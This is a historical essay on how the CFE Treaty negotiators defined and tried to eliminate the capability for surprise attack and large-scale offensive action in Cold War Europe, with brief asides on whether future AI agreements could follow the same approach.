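# The CFE mandate to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, and whether AI limits could follow it

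## The fear of surprise attack in Cold War Europe

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two Cold War military alliances, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited five types of conventional, or non-nuclear, weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Under their mandate, negotiators had to go beyond cutting numbers and eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. They therefore had to work out which weapons, in which places and at what state of readiness, gave an army that capability. Governments might face a comparable task in negotiating an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) if they wanted to prevent certain attacks without giving up the technology. The idea of limiting armies in this way grew out of the military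 situation in Germany in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Two alliances and one frontier

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, had sixteen members by 1988, among them the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. The Soviet Union and its East European allies created the Warsaw Pact in 1955, when West Germany entered NATO, and it had seven. Their armies faced each other across the inner-German border, which separated the Federal Republic of Germany in the west from the German Democratic Republic in the east. Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, a study for the American research institute RAND, counted the equivalent of 34 NATO divisions in West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Against them stood 57 Warsaw Pact divisions in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 26 of them Soviet. (A division is a formation of some 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers with its own tanks and guns.)

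West Germany was hard to defend. Its frontier with the Pact ran for 650 to 750 km, the Rhine lay only 150 to 200 km behind it, and Hamburg was even closer to the border. NATO planned to hold a line near the border, with its national armies side by side. It could not plan to give up ground and wait for help, because there was little ground to give and West Germany would not have stayed in the alliance on those terms. According to *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, an analysis in the files of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Soviet planners could not weigh an attack in Germany without considering the risk of nuclear war, which grew with the size and success of the attack. If the line broke, Western governments would have to choose between losing West Germany and using nuclear weapons first.

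Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO by about 3:1 in tanks and artillery and 2:1 in combat aircraft (Hansard, 1988). His figures came from a NATO count of November 1988. Two months later the Pact published its own count and declared "rough parity".

| Count | Tanks (Pact / NATO) | Ratio | Artillery (Pact / NATO) | Ratio |
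|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 51,500 / 16,424 | 3.1:1 | 43,400 / 14,458 | 3.0:1 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 59,470 / 30,690 | 1.9:1 | 71,560 / 57,060 | 1.3:1 |

*We Say/They Say* (Nash, 1989) set these figures side by side for American readers. Much of the gap comes from definitions. NATO counted only main battle tanks and guns of 100 mm and above, while the Pact included lighter tanks and guns from 75 mm, of which NATO had a great many (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). The Pact also counted weapons in depots, according to the tables in Bulgaria's letter to the United Nations (1989). NATO left out stored land weapons, saying that nobody could count the Pact's (Los Angeles Times, *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*).

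Both counts gave the Pact far more tanks, so the dispute was about what offset them. In July 1988 Dmitrii Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, addressed his Warsaw Pact colleagues in private. According to the summary reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, he conceded a lead of about 30,000 tanks but argued that better Western tanks, more American aircraft, and superior helicopters and anti-tank weapons made up for it. The claim of parity was therefore not just for the public, though Yazov may also have wanted to reassure his allies. American analysts also adjusted the counts, using a Pentagon scoring system that weighted weapons by quality and reduced the Pact's ground advantage in Central Europe to about 1.5:1.

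### How an armoured offensive works

Total force numbers are a poor measure of the danger of attack, because an attacker masses tanks and guns on a few narrow stretches of the front and holds the rest with weaker forces. Some 14 invasion corridors crossed the West German frontier, and NATO had to guard them all because it could not know which ones the Warsaw Pact would use.

Artillery opens the way for the assault. Marshal Konstantin Kazakov, a Soviet artillery commander, divided its work into three phases: preparation before the assault, support during it, and further support for troops advancing into the depth of the defence. After the preparatory fire, tanks and infantry in armoured vehicles drive into the battered sector together. The tanks supply protected firepower, and the infantry clear out defenders whose anti-tank missiles would otherwise stop the tanks.

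If the assault opens a gap in the defence, the attacker has a breakthrough. The attacker's commanders send their reserves there, armoured columns move fast through undefended country, and defenders on either side must fall back or be caught from behind. Rivers can still stop the columns, so a Soviet training text of 1973, translated by the CIA (1977), treats the assault crossing of water obstacles as an operation in its own right, alongside the breakthrough. Infantry seize the far bank and engineers bridge the river for the tanks.

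Aircraft meanwhile support the leading troops, bomb the roads and railways that bring up the defender's reserves, and fight for control of the air. Thomson considered NATO's air forces better than the Pact's and expected the Pact to try to destroy them at their bases. Fresh divisions, called follow-on forces, come up behind the leading troops to replace exhausted divisions and keep the advance going. The assault may never get through without guns, and even if it does, it soon halts without bridges or fresh divisions.

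An attacker can gain a large local advantage by concentrating its forces, even when the two sides are equal overall. Suppose each side has 18 divisions on a front of nine sectors. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it puts two divisions in each sector. The attacker puts six in one sector and spreads its other twelve over the remaining eight. It is weaker across those eight sectors, with 12 divisions against 16, but in the ninth it has six against two, or 3:1.

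Analysts of the period often assumed that an attack needs a local advantage of 3:1, and that an attacker could obtain it with 1.5:1 across the whole theatre. Thomson called the origins of these numbers "murky and dubious" and cited work by the analyst Steven Biddle in which an overall advantage of only 1.25:1 was enough for 3:1 in one sector out of nine. If an attacker has three units against one in a single sector and one against one in the other eight, its overall advantage is 11 to 9, or about 1.22:1, which is close to Biddle's figure. An attacker that accepts inferiority in the quiet sectors, as in the earlier example, needs no overall advantage.

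But an attacker can crowd only so many divisions into one sector. An attacking division needs perhaps 12.5 km of front for road space, by Thomson's figures, while a defender can usually hold with one division for every 25 km or so. If the front in the example is 650 km long, each sector is about 72 km wide. Six attacking divisions just fit, and the two defending divisions, with 36 km each, are spread too thin. If both armies double in size, the defender has four divisions per sector, or one for every 18 km, but the attacker can still bring only about six into the front line at once. The local ratio therefore drops to 1.5:1 until the divisions waiting behind can join in. On a front of fixed length, then, equal armies are safer when they are large, so shrinking both could make Europe less safe.

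It also explains why Thomson preferred to compare the forces each side had left after covering the front, which took about 22 divisions by American standards. An attacker uses these reserves to reinforce a breakthrough, and a defender uses them to close one. In his main scenario, the Pact's advantage was about 2:1 overall but about 4:1 in spare forces. In the simulations he reviewed, NATO's worst defeats came when its commander ran out of reserves and began to thin the front line.

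### Surprise attack and large-scale offensive action

An army may be able to attack suddenly without being able to sustain an offensive, or the reverse. A surprise attack uses forces already in place or quickly made ready, leaving the defender too little time to mobilise. It depends on readiness, position and warning time. Large-scale offensive action is a sustained campaign to break through defences and to seize and hold territory. It depends on mass and endurance, which require reserves, ammunition, replacement equipment and transport.

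Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe were fully manned and equipped in peacetime. Most of those in the western Soviet Union were not, and would have had to call up reservists, in some cases for most of their troops. The Pact could therefore have attacked early with a smaller force or later with a much larger one, and Thomson's scenarios show the drawbacks of each choice.

In the shortest scenario, the Pact prepares for five days and NATO for one. Many NATO units are still on the road when the attack begins, and the Pact finds wide gaps in the line. NATO probably loses decisively, perhaps within a week. But two more days of preparation might avert the defeat and leave the Pact in serious trouble, because its reinforcements from the Soviet Union would barely have set out. Thomson doubted that Soviet leaders would take that gamble. If the Pact prepares for ten days and NATO for five, more Soviet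 reinforcements have arrived or are on their way, and NATO might lose 100 to 200 km of northern Germany over a few weeks. If NATO has three weeks, its troops are well dug in with American and French reserves behind them, and the likely result is a slow war of attrition.

So the danger was greatest somewhere between a lightning strike and a full mobilisation, when the Pact had enough forces to sustain an attack but NATO had not had enough time to prepare. Other analysts disputed the judgements behind these scenarios. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, credited NATO's larger support organisation with a 50 per cent increase in fighting strength, assumed that Soviet reserve divisions would be slow to arrive, and found the balance roughly even. Thomson replied that such assumptions would produce a result favourable to NATO in almost any model. He more or less admitted that his own results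 also depended more on assumptions about readiness and warning than on the technical details of combat. This was useful for arms control, because an agreement can affect readiness and warning time as well as the total size of forces.

### Fifteen years of talks about troop numbers

Governments had been trying to reduce these armies since October 1973, in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks in Vienna. The reduction zone consisted of West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. These seven countries took part, as did the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, which all kept troops in the zone. France refused to join. Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, a French report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, counted more than 450 sessions without a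 tangible result.

NATO opened by proposing that the United States withdraw 29,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union an armoured army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks, after which each alliance would come down to 700,000 ground troops. The Pact wanted proportional cuts, which would have preserved the existing ratio, but in 1978 it accepted the common ceiling. This did not settle the talks, because the size of each side's cut depended on its starting strength, and the two sides disagreed about the Pact's. In 1976 the Pact had declared about 815,000 ground troops in the zone, while NATO had estimated 956,000. To reach 700,000, the Pact would have had to remove 115,000 soldiers by its own figure and 256,000 by NATO's.

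The talks never resolved this dispute, but it may not have caused their failure. In their report, Lellouche and Paolini called the dispute absurd because troop numbers in the zone changed all the time. They judged that it served mostly to hide a deadlock over what each side was prepared to give up.

Geography was the harder problem. The zone ended at the Soviet border, so a Soviet division withdrawn from East Germany would no longer have been covered by the agreement and could have returned by rail. On Thomson's planning figures, units from the western Soviet Union could return in one to two weeks, even with the change of railway gauge. American troops without equipment already in Europe would have needed several weeks, mostly to prepare for and make the sea crossing. NATO tried to address this through verification. In its last major offer, of December 1985 and January 1986, it asked for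 30 inspections a year, permanent posts to count troops entering and leaving, and notice of ground forces moving towards the zone. The Soviet delegation rejected these demands as exorbitant.

The reductions in that offer had shrunk to 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers, the latter about one division. Thomson estimated that the Pact would have to give up 20 to 30 divisions, by American standards, to improve NATO's position as much as a modest reinforcement of its own forces would. NATO also wanted to settle the number of soldiers first and leave weapons to a later stage, which was the wrong approach, or at least an incomplete one, because massed tanks and guns made a breakthrough possible.

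Around 1970, planners in the West German defence ministry under Helmut Schmidt drew up a scheme for the talks that called for significant cuts in offensive weapons, to prevent surprise attack, and for restrictions on troop movements outside the zone. The American administration rejected it because it wanted a quick agreement on troop levels, chiefly to head off a Senate move to bring soldiers home unilaterally. The talks ended in February 1989 having established little beyond the principles of equal ceilings, collective reductions and some form of verification.

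By then two ideas from outside the negotiations had gained a following in both halves of Europe. The first, common security, is the view that states which could destroy one another can be safe only together. *Conventional Disarmament in Europe* (Brie, Muller and colleagues, 1988), written in East Germany and Poland, took it from an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which had argued that "the security of one nation cannot be bought at the expense of others". The second, non-offensive defence, applied this idea to the design of armies. A state would rely on forces that could hold its own territory but not invade a neighbour's, such as a dispersed network of light anti-tank units with only a few mobile armoured formations inside it.

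## How offensive capability became the subject of negotiation, 1986 to January 1989

A Soviet offer to widen the area covered by force reductions opened the way to talks about offensive weapons. On 18 April 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said he was ready to reduce conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals. Limits across that area would still have covered a Soviet division moved from East Germany to Ukraine, unlike those under discussion in the Vienna troop talks. NATO's foreign ministers replied from Halifax, Canada, on 30 May. Their *Halifax Statement on Conventional Arms Control* (1986) called for a "verifiable, comprehensive and stable balance" at lower levels and set up a task force to work out how to reach it, but did not mention surprise attack.

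### Who first proposed the wording

The Warsaw Pact raised surprise attack twelve days later. Its leaders met in Budapest and appealed to NATO and all the countries of Europe, in a text that Hungary sent to the United Nations (Endreffy, 1986, *Lettre datée du 11 juin 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général*). They proposed that each alliance cut 100,000 to 150,000 troops within one or two years. Further cuts would reduce land and tactical air forces by about a quarter by the early 1990s, or more than 500,000 troops a side. They also proposed reducing tactical nuclear weapons with ranges of up to 1,000 km at the same time, and they accepted inspection on the ground, with control posts at railway junctions, airports and ports.

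The leaders also wanted to design the reductions to lower the risk of surprise attack. As early steps, they suggested a substantial cut in tactical aircraft and fewer troops along the line between the alliances. The Pact thought NATO was stronger in aircraft, so it probably had an attack from the west in mind as well. In a House of Lords answer printed in Hansard's *HL Deb 23 June 1986 vol 477 cc145-6WA* (1986), the British minister Baroness Young welcomed the East's recognition of "longstanding Western concerns" but questioned its presumption that the two sides were already equal.

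NATO took six months to produce a proposal of its own, partly because France and the United States disagreed about the forum. France wanted to negotiate within the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the 35-state process that had produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Americans objected that the CSCE decided by unanimity, so Malta or the Vatican could have blocked an agreement about Soviet tanks. According to the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Seeking Wider Talks on Cuts in Forces* (1986), they settled on talks among the 23 members of the two alliances, attending as individual countries rather than as blocs. West European ministers had also become more anxious about conventional forces after Gorbachev and President Reagan discussed deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik that October. Such cuts would have left Western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet army.

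NATO's *Brussels Declaration on Conventional Arms Control*, issued on 11 December 1986, called for talks with a "focus on the elimination of the capability for surprise attack" or for large-scale offensive action. This shifted the aim from reducing the risk of attack to eliminating the capability for it. Governments can reduce the risk of surprise attack with measures that treat both sides alike, such as smaller manoeuvres or fewer troops at the border. But a capability belongs to a particular army, and NATO maintained that only the Pact's army had this one. The new wording therefore implied that the East would have to give up more than the West.

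Delegates of the 23 states began consultations in Vienna on a mandate on 17 February 1987. In May the Pact's leaders met in Berlin and moved some way towards NATO's position. In their communiqué, which Ott (1987) sent to the United Nations for East Germany in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*, they conceded that imbalances had arisen "in certain elements" and proposed that whichever side was ahead should make the cuts. They also wanted both alliances to pull their most dangerous offensive weapons back from the zone of contact. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, noted that the leaders now called their doctrine "strictly defensive", though she suspected that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers had little enthusiasm for it.

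NATO ministers told their task force to press ahead with a draft mandate, and the alliance presented its proposal in Vienna in July 1987. Western diplomats said the talks would aim to end military inequalities and make a surprise attack by either side less likely, and by mid-December the 23 states had agreed on objectives and methods, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The World* (1987). In March 1988 NATO's heads of government published *Conventional Arms Control* (1988), whose list of objectives is almost identical to the one in the *Mandate for Negotiation on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1989).

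| Date | Source of the text | Aim concerning surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 1986 | NATO, Halifax | None stated |
| 11 June 1986 | Warsaw Pact, Budapest | Lower the risk of surprise attack |
| 11 December 1986 | NATO, Brussels | Eliminate the capability for surprise attack or large-scale offensive action |
| 29 May 1987 | Warsaw Pact, Berlin | Avert the danger of surprise attack and withdraw the most dangerous offensive weapons from the line of contact |
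| 2–3 March 1988 | NATO, Brussels summit | Eliminate both capabilities "as a matter of high priority" |
| 10 January 1989 | All 23 states, Vienna | Eliminate both capabilities "as a matter of priority" |

In this series, the Pact was first to connect force reductions with surprise attack, while NATO was first to make the capability itself the target and to add large-scale offensive action. Helmut Schmidt's planners had already wanted to cut offensive weapons for the same reason around 1970. It is less clear who wrote the final sentence, but NATO's July draft is the most likely source, because the wording follows the Brussels Declaration of 1986 much more closely than anything the Pact had published. NATO's leaders may only have repeated wording already under discussion in Vienna at their March summit, since the 23 had settled their objectives three months earlier.

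### What NATO meant by an offensive capability

In its March 1988 statement, NATO set out its aims and explained what gave an army offensive capability. It considered the essential ingredient to be the forward deployment of forces with rapid mobility and high firepower. Tanks and artillery were among the most decisive components. Soldiers mattered too, but their number alone was "an imprecise guide to offensive capability". This was a considerable change from the previous fifteen years of talks, which had been about troop numbers.

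NATO also rejected equal cuts, whether by number or by percentage, because they would have left the Pact far ahead. In November 1988, NATO counted 51,500 Pact tanks and 16,424 of its own. Removing a quarter of each side's tanks would have kept the ratio at 3.1:1, and removing 5,000 from each side would have raised it to about 4.1:1. NATO wanted to negotiate instead about "results and residual entitlements", meaning the number of weapons each side could keep. It expected the East to eliminate tens of thousands of weapons, including tanks and artillery pieces.

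It did not say how many Soviet tanks should be cut for each Western one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NATO communiqué targets conventional arms cuts and goal of 'stability'*, some American studies suggested five to eight, a ratio that governments might have struggled to defend to Western voters. The ratio also depends heavily on the ceiling. On NATO's November count, a common ceiling of 15,000 tanks would have required the Pact to cut about 26 tanks for every Western one, while a ceiling of 11,000 would have required between seven and eight. By negotiating over how many tanks would remain, NATO could let the ceiling determine the ratio of cuts.

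The Monitor also explained that the statement stressed "stability" because NATO governments wanted to discourage the belief that arms cuts in themselves promote peace. Public pressure for quick reductions might have left the Soviet Union still able to attack by surprise.

### The mandate, clause by clause

Representatives of the 23 states initialled the mandate at the Palais Liechtenstein in Vienna on 10 January 1989. They set three objectives: to establish a stable balance between smaller conventional forces, to remove disparities "prejudicial to stability and security", and, as a priority, to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action.

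A balance of forces would not by itself have removed the capability, because an army with no overall advantage could still concentrate for a breakthrough or strike before its opponent had mobilised. The negotiators listed the capability separately, which at least left room for measures beyond equal numbers.

The clause on methods allows "reductions, limitations, redeployment provisions, equal ceilings, and related measures, among others". Reductions remove weapons, while limitations prevent a state from building the number up again. Redeployment provisions move forces away from places where they could attack at short notice, and equal ceilings give both sides the same maximum. Moving tanks back from the border helps most against surprise attack, because the attacker must bring them forward again and may be seen doing so. It helps less against a campaign prepared over months, for which the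 total stock of weapons matters more. The list was open-ended, and the negotiators ranked none of its methods above the others. They required only that the measures be "militarily significant", which was presumably meant to rule out token withdrawals like those on offer at the end of the troop talks.

The measures had to cover the whole area of application, with provisions that varied by region where disparities called for it. A single ceiling from the Atlantic to the Urals would have allowed an alliance to concentrate its entire allowance in Germany. Regional limits alone might have let a state move its surplus into the region with the loosest rules, so the negotiators required any regional provisions to preclude circumvention. They also agreed to proceed step by step, so that no participant would be less secure at any stage. This protects a state that disarms early from a neighbour that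 still has its old forces, and both alliances had asked for it in 1986.

On verification, the participants accepted on-site inspections "as a matter of right". The Soviet delegation had refused NATO's inspection demands in the troop talks, so this was a large concession in principle. The participants left the number of inspections and the rules for them to the negotiation itself. They also agreed to exchange information in enough detail to verify compliance and to allow "a meaningful comparison of the capabilities of the forces involved", though they did not say what would make a comparison meaningful.

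Any agreement would be internationally binding. The mandate also preserved the compromise between Paris and Washington. The talks would take place within the CSCE framework, and the 23 would brief the other twelve CSCE states at least twice in each round and consider their views, but only the 23 would decide the results.

### Nuclear weapons, ships and chemical weapons

The dispute about whether to include nuclear weapons was thirty years old. In 1957 the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in East and West Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. As Lellouche and Paolini recount, NATO governments replied that such a zone would only increase the advantage of the Pact's larger conventional forces. Poland then offered to combine removing nuclear weapons with reducing conventional forces, and the West refused that too. The Pact revived this combination in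 its Budapest appeal of 1986 and repeated it at Berlin in 1987.

Within NATO, the British wanted to exclude nuclear weapons from the negotiation explicitly and the West Germans wanted to include them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In its March 1988 statement, NATO avoided the dispute by rejecting any proposal that would erode its nuclear deterrent, and the Greek government added a line recalling its own position on nuclear matters. NATO also argued that it would need nuclear weapons even if conventional forces were equal, because only nuclear weapons confronted an aggressor with an unacceptable risk. A single sentence in the final mandate excluded nuclear weapons from the negotiation.

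That still left weapons with both a conventional and a nuclear use, including many combat aircraft and heavy guns. If states could have exempted these weapons, they could have kept large numbers of aircraft and guns outside any ceiling by giving them a nuclear role. Treating them as a separate class would have turned the talks into a negotiation over nuclear delivery systems. The 23 states agreed that having other capabilities would neither exclude a conventional weapon from the negotiation nor put it in a separate category, so a gun that could fire nuclear shells would be treated like any other gun. The Pact thereby kept NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft within the scope of the talks, while NATO kept its warheads out.

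Negotiators on AI would face a similar choice, because a data centre that trains a military model can usually train a civilian one as well. An agreement that exempted equipment with more than one use would cover very little.

The mandate excluded naval forces and confined the talks to land-based forces. This suited NATO, because its American reinforcements had to come by sea and its carriers could bring aircraft that would not count toward limits on land-based forces. The Pact seems not to have made including ships a condition of the talks. Its Budapest appeal dealt only with land and air forces, and its leaders raised navies in a separate communiqué, suggesting that the Soviet and American fleets leave the Mediterranean together. Governments were already negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in separate talks in Geneva.

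The area of application covered all the participants' land in Europe, including islands. In the Soviet Union it stopped at the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. In Turkey the negotiators drew a line through named towns from the eastern border to the Mediterranean coast and left out the land south and east of it.

### Gorbachev's speech of 7 December 1988

With the mandate almost finished, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would make unilateral reductions, whatever happened in Vienna. The Los Angeles Times (1988) printed the text. The Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 men in two years. By 1991 the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would cut its forces in those three countries by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. In all, it would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800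 combat aircraft from its European territory and that of its allies.

Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing troops and assault-crossing units, with their equipment, from the same three countries. Without assault-crossing units, an armoured column might have had to stop at the Weser or the Rhine. A defending army has less use for such units so far forward, so withdrawing them would have reduced the ability to attack out of proportion to their numbers. The Soviet divisions that stayed were to give up many of their tanks and become "strictly defensive", which would have had the same effect.

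If the cuts had come entirely from the forces in NATO's November count, the Pact's advantage would have fallen from 3.1:1 to about 2.5:1 in tanks and from 3.0:1 to about 2.4:1 in artillery. These figures are rough because the two sides defined both weapons differently. The Pact would still have been well ahead, and after two years it would still have had Soviet armour in East Germany. But a short-notice attack depended on the forward tank divisions and crossing units that Gorbachev proposed to remove, so the cuts would have reduced the threat of surprise attack more than they changed the overall balance.

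Gorbachev's speech came too late to shape the mandate's objectives, which the 23 had settled a year earlier, but it made the East's acceptance of them more believable. At Budapest the Pact had asked each alliance to give up half a million men. Gorbachev now promised a cut of that size from the Soviet Union alone, though from its forces worldwide, not only those in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the speech surprised American officials and that the incoming administration of George Bush was reluctant to meet him even halfway. NATO issued a statement on conventional forces the following day but had drafted much of it beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Reacts to Gorbachev, Calls for Cuts*. In his encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty*, the American scholar Richard Falkenrath gives Gorbachev most of the credit for the agreement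 because he was willing to overrule his own General Staff during the negotiations.

### An aim without a measure

The negotiators agreed to eliminate a capability without specifying how to tell when it was gone. The mandate contains no ratio of forces, no minimum warning time and no distance that an attacker must be unable to cover. NATO's own test, in March 1988, was that attack should no longer be "a feasible option". That test depends on what counts as feasible, and one general staff may see an acceptable gamble in an attack that another would rule out.

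NATO and the Pact would have found it hard to agree on a measure of offensive capability. Any estimate of the threat from a given number of tanks depends on assumptions about support forces and reserves, and Thomson and Posen had already disagreed about those assumptions. To set a threshold, the two sides would first have had to agree on a model of the war, and each would have known which assumptions favoured it.

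NATO gained a good deal from the vagueness. It could demand very unequal cuts without committing itself to a figure that might divide its members or alarm voters. It could also maintain, as it had in March 1988, that its own forces had no such offensive capability, and so argue that it had little to give up. If the first round of reductions proved too small, NATO could cite the same aim to ask for more.

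The mandate did not require the Soviet Union and its allies to admit that they were the threat. It names neither alliance as the stronger, and it commits "each and every participant" to contribute to the objectives. The Pact could therefore sign in January and publish a claim of rough parity later that month. It could also use the same wording to argue against NATO's aircraft, which it regarded as the West's means of striking first. Because nobody had defined offensive capability, Soviet generals did not have to accept a Western account of what their divisions were for.

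Both sides also avoided the argument over data that had run through the troop talks. The mandate does not state how many weapons each country had in 1989, and it leaves the exchange of figures to the later negotiation. This is probably one reason why the consultations took less than two years. The drawback was that a country could comply with its limits and still be able to launch a large-scale attack. Inspectors can check whether a country has more tanks than its ceiling allows, but they cannot check in the same way whether it has lost the ability to attack. In practice, the negotiators who chose which weapons to limit, and at what numbers, would decide what the objective meant. According to the chronology kept by NTI, an American security organisation, the old troop talks closed on 2 February 1989, and the delegations that had to make those choices met in Vienna on 9 March.

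## Choosing five kinds of weapon, 1988 to 1990

Three months before the delegations met in Vienna, NATO named the weapons it wanted to limit. On 8 December 1988, the day after Gorbachev's speech, its ministers said the main threat to stability in Europe came from weapons that could be used for large-scale offensives and were capable of "seizing and holding territory". According to NATO's *Statement issued by the North Atlantic Council on Conventional Arms Control* (1988), these were above all main battle tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers. The treaty of November 1990 limits all three. It also limits combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which cannot hold ground, because the Warsaw Pact insisted on counting them and President Bush agreed in May 1989.

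### The test of seizing and holding territory

NATO's test follows the course of an armoured offensive, in which artillery opens the way and tanks and infantry then occupy the ground. Aircraft can destroy a column or cut a railway line, but they cannot occupy a town. A country with many aircraft and few tanks could therefore do its neighbour great damage without taking much of its land.

The test also suited NATO. Its ministers pointed out that the East had a "massive preponderance" in exactly these weapons, and that the Soviet Union alone had more tanks and artillery than the other 22 states combined. Aircraft, which Thomson rated as a Western strength, failed the test. Favoring NATO doesn't make the test a bad one, but it overlooks how much an offensive depends on aircraft. Thomson expected the Pact to attack NATO's air bases, which would make little sense if aircraft mattered little to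 the ground battle.

The test also covers only part of the mandate. Seizing and holding territory is large-scale offensive action, but surprise attack depends more on position and readiness. To address surprise attack, NATO looked at where forces were stationed rather than at their weapons. It considered troops on foreign soil, particularly those in active combat units, "especially relevant to surprise attack" and wanted to limit them separately.

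NATO gave figures only for tanks. It proposed about 40,000 for the whole of Europe, close to half the existing number, and no more than about 12,000 for any one country. Archie Hamilton told the House of Commons in February that the two alliances would share the 40,000 equally, though NATO's statement had not mentioned such a division (Hansard, 1989). The French disliked any formula that set one bloc against the other, according to *Inspections and Verification*, part of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1991 report on the treaty. NATO therefore spoke of "groups" of countries, and the term stayed in the treaty.

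### The opening proposals of March 1989

When the talks began on 9 March, NATO proposed that each side keep 20,000 tanks, 28,000 armoured combat vehicles and 16,500 artillery pieces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology*. No country could have more than 30 per cent of the combined total in any category. NATO also wanted to limit the weapons each country kept on foreign territory. *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (1989), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, put that limit at 3,200 tanks a side, about 7,600 fewer than the Soviet Union had in Eastern Europe.

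The same paper shows how unequal the cuts would have been. NATO now counted 22,224 tanks, presumably because it had added those in depots, and would have had to give up 2,224 of them. The Pact would have had to give up 31,500, about fourteen for every tank NATO gave up.

The Pact began with a three-stage formula that Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had outlined on 6 March. Both sides would first go down to equal ceilings 10 to 15 per cent below the level of whichever side had less. They would then cut a further 25 per cent, and finally give their forces a "strictly defensive character". The chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, offered a timetable that ended in 2000 but no numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East-West Conventional Arms Talks Start*.

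Without agreed data, the formula could not produce a single ceiling. On NATO's count of November 1988, NATO had 16,424 tanks, and the first stage would have produced a ceiling of between 14,000 and 14,800. On the Pact's count, NATO had 30,690 tanks, and the ceiling would have been between 26,000 and 27,600. NATO specified the number of weapons each side could keep, so it did not have to agree first on how many there were.

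### Aircraft and helicopters

The larger disagreement was over what to count. The Pact wanted ceilings on aircraft, helicopters and troops as well as on the three kinds of ground weapon, and Shevardnadze gave aircraft high priority. NATO replied that aircraft were not critical to seizing and holding territory.

Soviet officials believed that NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft, which attack targets on the ground, than the Warsaw Pact. They had offered to give up 20,000 tanks if the West gave up the 1,400 aircraft. American and Soviet specialists argued over this lead during a week of meetings in Moscow in September 1988, which *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* (*Defense & Disarmament Alternatives*, 1989) describes. The Americans said that the lead disappeared if the count included Soviet interceptors, the fighters that shoot down other aircraft. They conceded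 that NATO had better technology but thought the Pact's ground-based air defences made up for it.

On 23 May 1989 the Pact accepted NATO's figures for tanks and armoured vehicles and put forward its own for everything else. An American official called the Soviet acceptance of tight limits "really astonishing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Proposes Big Cuts in Its Conventional Forces*. The Soviet Union also indicated it would cut 3,955 aircraft and 850 helicopters. NATO still opposed any limit on aircraft that day.

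Six days later it changed its position. At a NATO summit in Brussels, Bush proposed limiting all land-based combat aircraft and helicopters to 15 per cent below NATO's existing total. The White House (1989) described the wider package as a way to "lock in" Eastern acceptance of the limits on ground weapons. In other words, NATO had obtained most of what it wanted on ground weapons and offered to include aircraft to secure it. Britain and France resented the decision, according to the Heritage Foundation, because they had wanted to leave aircraft for later talks. NATO presented its new figures on 13 July.

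| Ceiling for each side | NATO, March 1989 | Pact, May 1989 | NATO, July 1989 | Treaty, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 16,500 | 24,000 | 16,500 to 24,000, depending on definitions | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | None | 1,500 (strike aircraft only) | 5,700 | 6,800 |
| Helicopters | None | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

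General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told the Senate committee that the treaty went well beyond NATO's first proposal. It covers two more kinds of weapon and, by the end, its definition of a tank included much lighter vehicles. The table seems to show the opposite for armoured vehicles and artillery, because their ceilings went up, but how strict a ceiling is depends on what counts towards it.

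Adding aircraft probably made the list a better description of an offensive, since armoured columns rely on air support. The Pact had its own reasons for raising the subject, but it had a good case. Once NATO agreed to include aircraft, the ability to seize and hold territory was no longer the test for every category. The five categories were the main weapons that an attacking force would use together.

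### Interceptors, trainers and naval aircraft

After agreeing to count aircraft, the two sides spent more than a year negotiating which ones to include. The Soviet Union wanted to count strike aircraft and exclude those it considered defensive. The Heritage Foundation reported that this would have exempted roughly 7,000 Soviet aircraft by NATO's count, including modern fighters such as the MiG-31. Virtually all NATO aircraft would have counted, because most, such as the F-16, could attack ground targets as well as fight in the air. NATO objected that crews could fit interceptors for ground attack in wartime, and that interceptors could shoot down NATO aircraft even if Moscow called them defensive.

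The second objection is more relevant to the mandate. If an attacker's fighters control the sky, its armoured columns can move by day, so even aircraft that drop no bombs can help an offensive.

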